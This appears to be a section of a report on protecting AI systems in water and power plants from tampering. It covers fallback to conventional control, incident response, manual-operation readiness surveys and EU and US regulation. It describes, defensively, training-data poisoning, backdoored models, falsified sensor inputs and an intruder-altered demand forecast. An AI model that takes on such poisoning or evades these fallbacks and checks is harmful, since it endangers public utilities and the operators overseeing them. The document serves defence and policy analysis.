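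The most important limits should not depend on software that an intruder can rewrite, as intruders did with PLC programs in 2026. A mechanical float switch can cut the power to a tank's inlet pump when the water reaches a set height, even if the level sensor, the PLC and the AI all indicate that the tank is half empty. But the switch prevents only overflows, and would not react to a chemical dose that was slightly too low. It can also get stuck after years without use, so staff have to test it. An attacker who only wants to stop the plant may trip the switch.

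### Returning to conventional automation

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to set thresholds at which a plant stops using AI and returns to conventional automation. They also want a failsafe that can return the process to automation without AI or to manual control. For the pumps, the fallback could be an ordinary pressure controller or a fixed daily schedule. The plant might switch to it when:

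- the model's checksum does not match the approved version
- the AI server has sent nothing for five minutes
- the pressure sensor and an independent gauge have differed by more than 0.3 bar for ten minutes

These values are illustrations. A wrong checksum justifies switching to the conventional controller at once, but a brief disagreement between gauges may be noise. The conventional controller should start from each pump's current speed to avoid a sudden change in pressure. A person should approve the return to AI control, or a reading close to the threshold could make the plant switch back and forth.

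The right fallback depends on what the intruder has compromised. An ordinary pressure controller will probably work well if the intruder has altered the model. But if the intruder is falsifying the pressure sensor, the controller will act on the same false readings as the AI, and operators will need another sensor or manual control. The agencies also warn that when AI controls equipment directly, a problem can escalate before operators notice it. Fast processes therefore need an automatic fallback, but operators can switch off a maintenance model by hand if it only gives advice once a week.

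Manual operation is the last resort, and it takes many people. Suppose somebody has to visit each of the 50 pumping stations every six hours, and each visit takes half an hour including travel:

50 × 4 × 0.5 = 100 hours of work a day

That is more than 12 eight-hour shifts. A utility with six operators might manage the most important stations for a day or two, but it could not continue for a week.

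### Responding to an incident

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to include attacks on AI in their incident response plans, along with ways to bypass or replace each AI system. The details depend on the plant. Suppose a technician finds that a pump is vibrating far more than its readings indicate, while the AI server keeps adjusting the pump's speed.

Staff first block the model's commands to SCADA and switch the pumps to the fallback in the same step, because a pump that suddenly receives no instructions could cause an accident. They then disconnect the model's server from the network and disable its accounts, including the vendor's. They should leave the server on if that is safe, since its memory may contain evidence that disappears when the power goes off.

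The next priority is to keep the process safe. Operators check pressures and tank levels on gauges at the equipment, because the intruder may also have changed what the SCADA screens show. If they cannot confirm that the pump is safe to run, they stop it and use another. They should also assume for now that the intruder can reach other machines, and look for unexpected changes in the PLCs' programs.

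Investigators then preserve the evidence before anyone reinstalls software. They copy the model, its settings, the access logs and the server's memory. They also need the exact inputs the model received and the outputs it gave, which allow a useful test. They can run the recorded inputs through a clean copy of the approved model:

- If the clean copy gives a different output, somebody has probably changed the model, its settings or the serving software.
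- If the output is the same, the inputs may have been false, the training data may have been poisoned, or the model may simply have made a mistake.

A language model's answers vary, so investigators would have to repeat the test several times. They would also need every document the model had processed.

To find the last trustworthy data and model, investigators estimate when the intruder first got in. Suppose the utility retrains its model at the start of each month on all the data up to that point. The table shows the last trustworthy data and model for different dates of entry.

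| Model version | Trained on data up to | If the intruder entered on 10 March | If the intruder entered on 20 January |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 31 December | Usable | Usable |
| February | 31 January | Usable | Suspect |
| March | 28 February | Usable | Suspect |
| April | 31 March | Suspect | Suspect |

If investigators date the intruder's entry to 10 March, the utility can go back to the March version. If they later find that the intruder logged in on 20 January, it can go back only to the January version. The file must also match a checksum kept somewhere the intruder could not reach, because the intruder could have altered a stored copy.

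The utility should retrain only after it has blocked the intruder's way in and replaced the stolen passwords, or the new model may learn from false readings again. Engineers rebuild the training server from clean software and leave out data from the suspect period. Leaving out that data can make the model less accurate. For example, if the utility fitted new bearings in February, a model trained on data up to 31 December has no readings from them, so engineers may have to collect several weeks of new readings before it works well.

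The new model can return to service in stages. For example, it might receive live readings for two weeks while only engineers see its recommendations and compare them with independent measurements. It could then advise operators, and later adjust the pumps within tighter limits than before. The utility should keep the fallback ready throughout, because investigators may have missed something.

### How ready plants are to run by hand

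The best recent figures on manual operation come from the SANS Institute's ninth annual survey (SANS Institute, *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights*, 2026), which covered 696 practitioners and appeared on 10 November 2026. SANS asked whether critical operations could continue in manual mode, without central control, for more than 48 hours. Zorz reports that 15% said they were fully capable and 34% partially capable, while 40% did not know.

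The survey recorded opinions about readiness and did not test it. Hinton (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, notes that seven vendors sponsored it. The question was also not about AI. A plant that loses only an AI model usually still has SCADA and its conventional controllers, so the 15% figure probably understates how many plants could cope with that loss. The figure is more relevant to an attack that also makes SCADA untrustworthy.

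Forty-eight hours is a modest target compared with how long ransomware shutdowns can last. Hinton reports that 31% of the ransomware incidents in the survey kept a facility or system down for 8 to 30 days, and another 11% did so for one to three months. The longest shutdown lasted a year, according to Muncaster. But manual operation can work, as it did at Plymouth's pumping stations in July 2026.

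Senior security executives were far more confident than the practitioners. In a separate SANS survey, all the executives who answered expected production to continue if their office IT were fully compromised. Of these, 38% expected it to continue indefinitely on isolated control systems, and 62% expected to manage for a time with manual controls. The two groups' answers do not directly contradict each other, because the questions differed and a plant can lose its office network while SCADA still works. SANS did not disclose how many executives responded. Only 14% of them reported routine technical testing, which is a weak basis for such confidence.

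Many organisations rarely practise their resilience plans. In the main survey, 29% tested them at least once a year and 16% had never formally tested them. Executives said that their incident exercises required office IT security staff in 83% of cases but plant managers and front-line operators in only 58%. The operators who would have to run the plant manually are therefore often not required to attend. The SANS Institute recommends testing the plans with these operators every year and, elsewhere, holding quarterly incident exercises informed by engineers.

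Among organisations that tested every year and included OT in their recovery plans, 46% expected to restore their most critical facility within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. Testing may help, but organisations that test may also have more money and staff, and both figures are expectations, not measured recovery times. In 2023, 56% of respondents to the SANS Institute survey had a documented and exercised plan for reduced or manual operation. Having a plan is different from being able to run for 48 hours, so the lower 2026 results do not show that readiness has declined.

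Manual operation also depends on a few experienced people. In 2026, 68% of survey respondents said that losing one or two key individuals would delay their response or put it at severe risk, and 5% reported no such dependence. Even a plant with good written procedures may rely on one technician's knowledge of its equipment, such as which valve sticks.

AI could make this dependence worse. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and may miss safety information that the AI has missed. This is plausible because an operator who no longer chooses pump speeds gets little practice at it. But the agencies do not measure the loss, and the published SANS results do not compare plants that use AI with plants that don't, so neither source shows how much skill operators have lost or whether AI was the cause.

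A plant can measure this effect by having operators run one pump without AI for a shift each month, while a supervisor records how long they take to reach the right pressure and how many mistakes they make. The exercise should sometimes include a false reading, because recognising a bad instrument is a different skill from operating a valve. If the times or mistakes increase from year to year, operators need more practice without AI, even if the AI has never failed.

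## What laws, standards and official guidance require

As of December 2026, no law in force in the EU or the US appears to specifically require infrastructure operators to protect their AI models from poisoning or false inputs, though general cybersecurity laws cover many of the computers that run the models. The EU has postponed its AI-specific duties until December 2027, and the most detailed guidance on AI in operational technology is voluntary.

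| Regime | Who it applies to | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Companies that supply or use certain AI systems | Binding from 2 December 2027 for infrastructure |
| NIS2 directive (EU) | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, water and transport | Binding through national laws |
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Manufacturers of software and connected devices | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026, most others from 11 December 2027 |
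| NERC CIP (North America) | Owners and operators of the high-voltage grid | Binding |
| CIRCIA reporting rule (US) | Critical infrastructure organisations | Not final at the last report, on 10 November |
| Joint guidance, ETSI and NIST documents | Anyone who chooses to follow them | Voluntary |

### When the AI Act treats infrastructure AI as high-risk

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, for infrastructure these are safety components used to manage and operate critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A port's berth scheduler and a freight company's customs assistant are not on that list, even if an attack on them could delay a lot of goods.

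A utility's AI is not high-risk just because a utility uses it. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of optimisation, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

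AI that keeps the grid stable, distributes load or carries out switching is covered, according to E & M powernews' *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure* (2026). A model that adjusts pump speeds to save energy is harder to classify. Its vendor can call it an optimisation tool, but a wrong speed might lower the water pressure enough to endanger health. If an independent interlock prevents that, the vendor has a better argument that the model is not a safety component.

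Many anomaly detectors may also fall outside the high-risk category. A non-binding explanatory recital to the original Act excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. A detector that detects only intruders would therefore not be high-risk, but one that also warns of dangerous pressure might be. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are meant to help with such cases, but they are not binding either, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

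The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for infrastructure, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market by then come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. This exemption covers a whole type and model, so a vendor that sells one unit in November 2027 can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements. Ordinary retraining can introduce poisoned data, but it may well not count as a design change. Systems intended for public authorities, which could include some municipal utilities, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

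Requirements for AI in machinery, such as factory robots, will apply later. The omnibus moved machinery out of the AI Act's main high-risk regime, and the European Commission must add comparable requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. The text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya lists attacks that technical measures must address "where appropriate":

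- manipulation of the training data
- manipulation of pre-trained components used in training
- inputs designed to make the model err
- attacks on confidentiality

The measures must prevent, detect and respond to these attacks. The third item covers falsified sensor readings and could plausibly cover prompt injection, which the list does not mention.

These duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A utility that builds a model for its own use can also be a provider. A utility that buys a model has lighter duties, which E & M powernews summarises as operating it properly, having qualified staff supervise it, keeping records and reporting serious incidents.

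Article 15 does not set a minimum score for resisting an attack, so it is unclear, for example, whether a regulator would accept a detector that, like those in the water experiments, catches most undisguised attacks but few disguised ones. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) identifies shortcomings in these provisions and offers its analysis to the people developing technical standards.

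A company that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has formally recognised for this purpose, is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. At the time of that update, they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management. The others were still in development, so vendors had no officially recognised test for resistance to poisoning.

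### NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act

NIS2 requires organisations to take proportionate measures to protect the network and information systems they use, including access control, backups and supplier security. It does not treat AI separately, but data historians, training servers and model servers all count as such systems, whether or not the model is a safety component. NIS2 therefore already covers much of the infrastructure an attacker would have to break into to poison a model.

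The directive's definition of an incident also suits poisoning, because it includes events that compromise the integrity of stored data. Organisations have to report only significant incidents, those that have caused or could cause severe operational disruption, severe financial loss or considerable damage to others. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The European Commission (2026) has proposed amendments to simplify the directive.

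The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers, not operators, to design secure products, handle vulnerabilities and provide security updates. Since September 2026, manufacturers have also had to report severe incidents affecting a product's security and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. These duties do not cover a model that a utility trains only for its own use, because the model is not a product on the market.

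If a high-risk AI product meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements, it also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, so the manufacturer does not need a second assessment. Protection against poisoning therefore depends on how carefully the manufacturer covered the model and its training data in the Cyber Resilience Act assessment. Article 15's accuracy and robustness requirements still apply separately.

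### American rules for the power grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, which are mandatory for the high-voltage grid. The standards have no separate category for AI and apply to computers according to their possible effect on the grid. The main test is whether the loss or misuse of a computer could affect the grid's reliable operation within 15 minutes.

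An AI system that adjusts generators from a control room would probably meet that test. A model that forecasts tomorrow's demand usually would not, because operators have hours to correct forecast errors. Many of the same rules can still apply to a forecasting server if it is inside the protected network of a control system that meets the test.

Owners of systems with a high or medium impact on the grid must control access, approve and record software changes, manage supplier risks and report certain incidents, some within an hour. These rules would cover much of the software around a model. They do not specifically mention weights or training data, so an owner who treats a retrained model as data instead of software might not record the change.

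The power grid's standards generally do not cover local distribution networks, and American water utilities have no federal equivalent. A 2018 law requires water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess risks to their electronic systems but does not require specific defences. The water utilities that intruders disrupted in July 2026 were therefore subject to fewer binding rules than the power grid.

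### The unfinished American reporting rule

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) will require organisations to report qualifying incidents to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing they occurred, and ransom payments within 24 hours. The rule implementing this is not final. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reports that it went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still pending on 10 November. CISA had missed its legal deadline of October 2025. For now, only federal civilian agencies must report to CISA.

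CISA's April 2024 proposed rule defines a reportable incident by its effects, including a substantial loss of integrity in an information system, a serious impact on the safety of operational systems, and a disruption of services. An attack on a model or its training data could qualify if the effect were large enough. The proposal also covers unauthorised access through a compromised supplier or cloud service, without setting a comparable minimum for the damage. An intrusion through a vendor's cloud could therefore be reportable even if the same intrusion using a stolen employee password would not be. The final rule may differ.

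CISA also introduced a more detailed voluntary reporting form in November, with headings for malware, social engineering, hacking techniques and insiders. A utility could describe a poisoned model under several of these headings, but none is specific to AI, so CISA may have difficulty counting such cases.

### Voluntary guidance and standards

The joint guidance of December 2025 is the most specific official document on AI in operational technology (OT). Nine agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote it. Its four principles are to understand AI, consider whether and how to use it in OT, establish governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes. The guidance has no legal force, and the agencies only "encourage" operators to follow these principles.

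The firmest statement in the nine agencies' guidance is that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in operational technology (OT). Even this statement is not binding on companies, and it appears in a table of risks rather than among the four principles. The NSA (2025), one of the nine agencies, summarises the advice more broadly, saying that operators should use AI only when its benefits clearly outweigh the risks.

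Operators can make parts of the guidance binding by putting them into contracts. CISA and the other agencies want vendors to disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. They also suggest that contracts state how a vendor may use plant data. A large utility can probably insist on such terms, but a small one may have to accept the vendor's standard contract.

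In 2026, ETSI, a European standards body, published EN 304 223, a baseline standard for AI security. It grew out of a British code of practice and has 13 principles, covering an AI system from design to retirement. Its provisions include having operators analyse their logs for unexpected behaviour, including behaviour caused by poisoned data. It is not one of the AI Act's harmonised standards, so following it does not create a presumption of compliance with the Act.

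NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is also voluntary. In an April 2026 concept note, NIST proposed a version of the framework for critical infrastructure, known as a profile. The note describes planned work, so operators cannot yet treat it as a set of requirements.

### A poisoned forecast that causes no outage

Suppose an intruder alters old load figures in a utility's data historian. The forecasting model retrains on them and predicts demand 6% too high for six weeks. The utility spends €400,000 on power it does not need, but no customer loses supply. The table shows how each regime would probably treat this case if the utility were in its territory.

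| Regime | Does anyone have to prevent it? | Does anyone have to report it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, from December 2027 | The provider, but only if the model is a safety component | Probably not |
| NIS2 | The utility must take proportionate measures to protect its systems | Only if the incident was significant |
| Cyber Resilience Act | The manufacturer must secure any product it sells, from December 2027 | The manufacturer, if attackers exploited a flaw in the product or severely affected its security |
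| NERC CIP | The utility, if the systems involved are in scope, which a forecasting server often is not | Only if the intruder also compromised, or tried to compromise, a system in scope |
| CIRCIA | No, it deals only with reporting | Not yet, and possibly under the final rule |
| Joint guidance, ETSI and NIST | No, but they recommend precautions | No |

A forecast that only guides power purchases is probably not a safety component under the AI Act. If the utility also uses it to keep the grid stable, the provider would have to take measures against poisoning. Even then, wasting €400,000 is unlikely to count as a serious incident, which the Act defines by consequences such as serious harm to people or property, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

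NIS2 is the law most likely to require a report, because it covers harm an incident could have caused as well as harm it did cause. If a false forecast could have left the grid short of reserves on a cold evening, the utility should probably report it. If the only possible effect was financial, whether the utility must report depends on its size. A loss of €400,000 might be severe for a small municipal supplier but not for a national one.

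The reporting deadlines under NIS2 and CIRCIA start only when a utility becomes aware of an incident or reasonably believes that one occurred. An engineer who blames bad forecasts on model drift may retrain the model without reporting anything. Reporting laws are therefore of little use for poisoning unless operators keep the checksums, logs and old data needed to distinguish tampering from error.

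### Arguments over AI-specific rules

Supporters of AI-specific rules can point to the poisoned forecast, because rules based on outages or on effects within 15 minutes can miss an attack that slowly makes decisions worse. Buyers also cannot tell from a model's weights whether it contains a backdoor, so vendors have little commercial reason to prevent one. The omnibus similarly justifies the AI Act as dealing with risks such as unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness and vulnerability to attack.

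*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the omnibus mostly postponed its requirements. In the US, an incident at a utility can already require reports to several federal agencies with different deadlines and definitions, according to *CIRCIA Harmonization* (Ampyx Cyber, 2026). *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (Federal News Network, 2026) reports that the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, has promised that the CIRCIA rule will fit existing requirements. Requiring a separate report for AI incidents would make harmonization harder.

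A technical objection is that a legal duty to prevent poisoning may increase paperwork more than security, because no one can prove that a typical neural network resists poisoning. AI rules would also not have removed the internet-facing PLCs that intruders used in 2026, and a small utility's only security engineer may not have time both to disconnect such controllers and to document a forecasting model.

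A narrower change would name models and training data in existing incident definitions and require a report only when there is evidence of tampering, such as an unexplained edit to the historian, even without an outage. The evidence requirement would keep ordinary model drift out of the statistics. This change would close most of the reporting gap in the forecasting case without creating another regulator. It would not make vendors test their models before selling them, which is the better argument for keeping Article 15.
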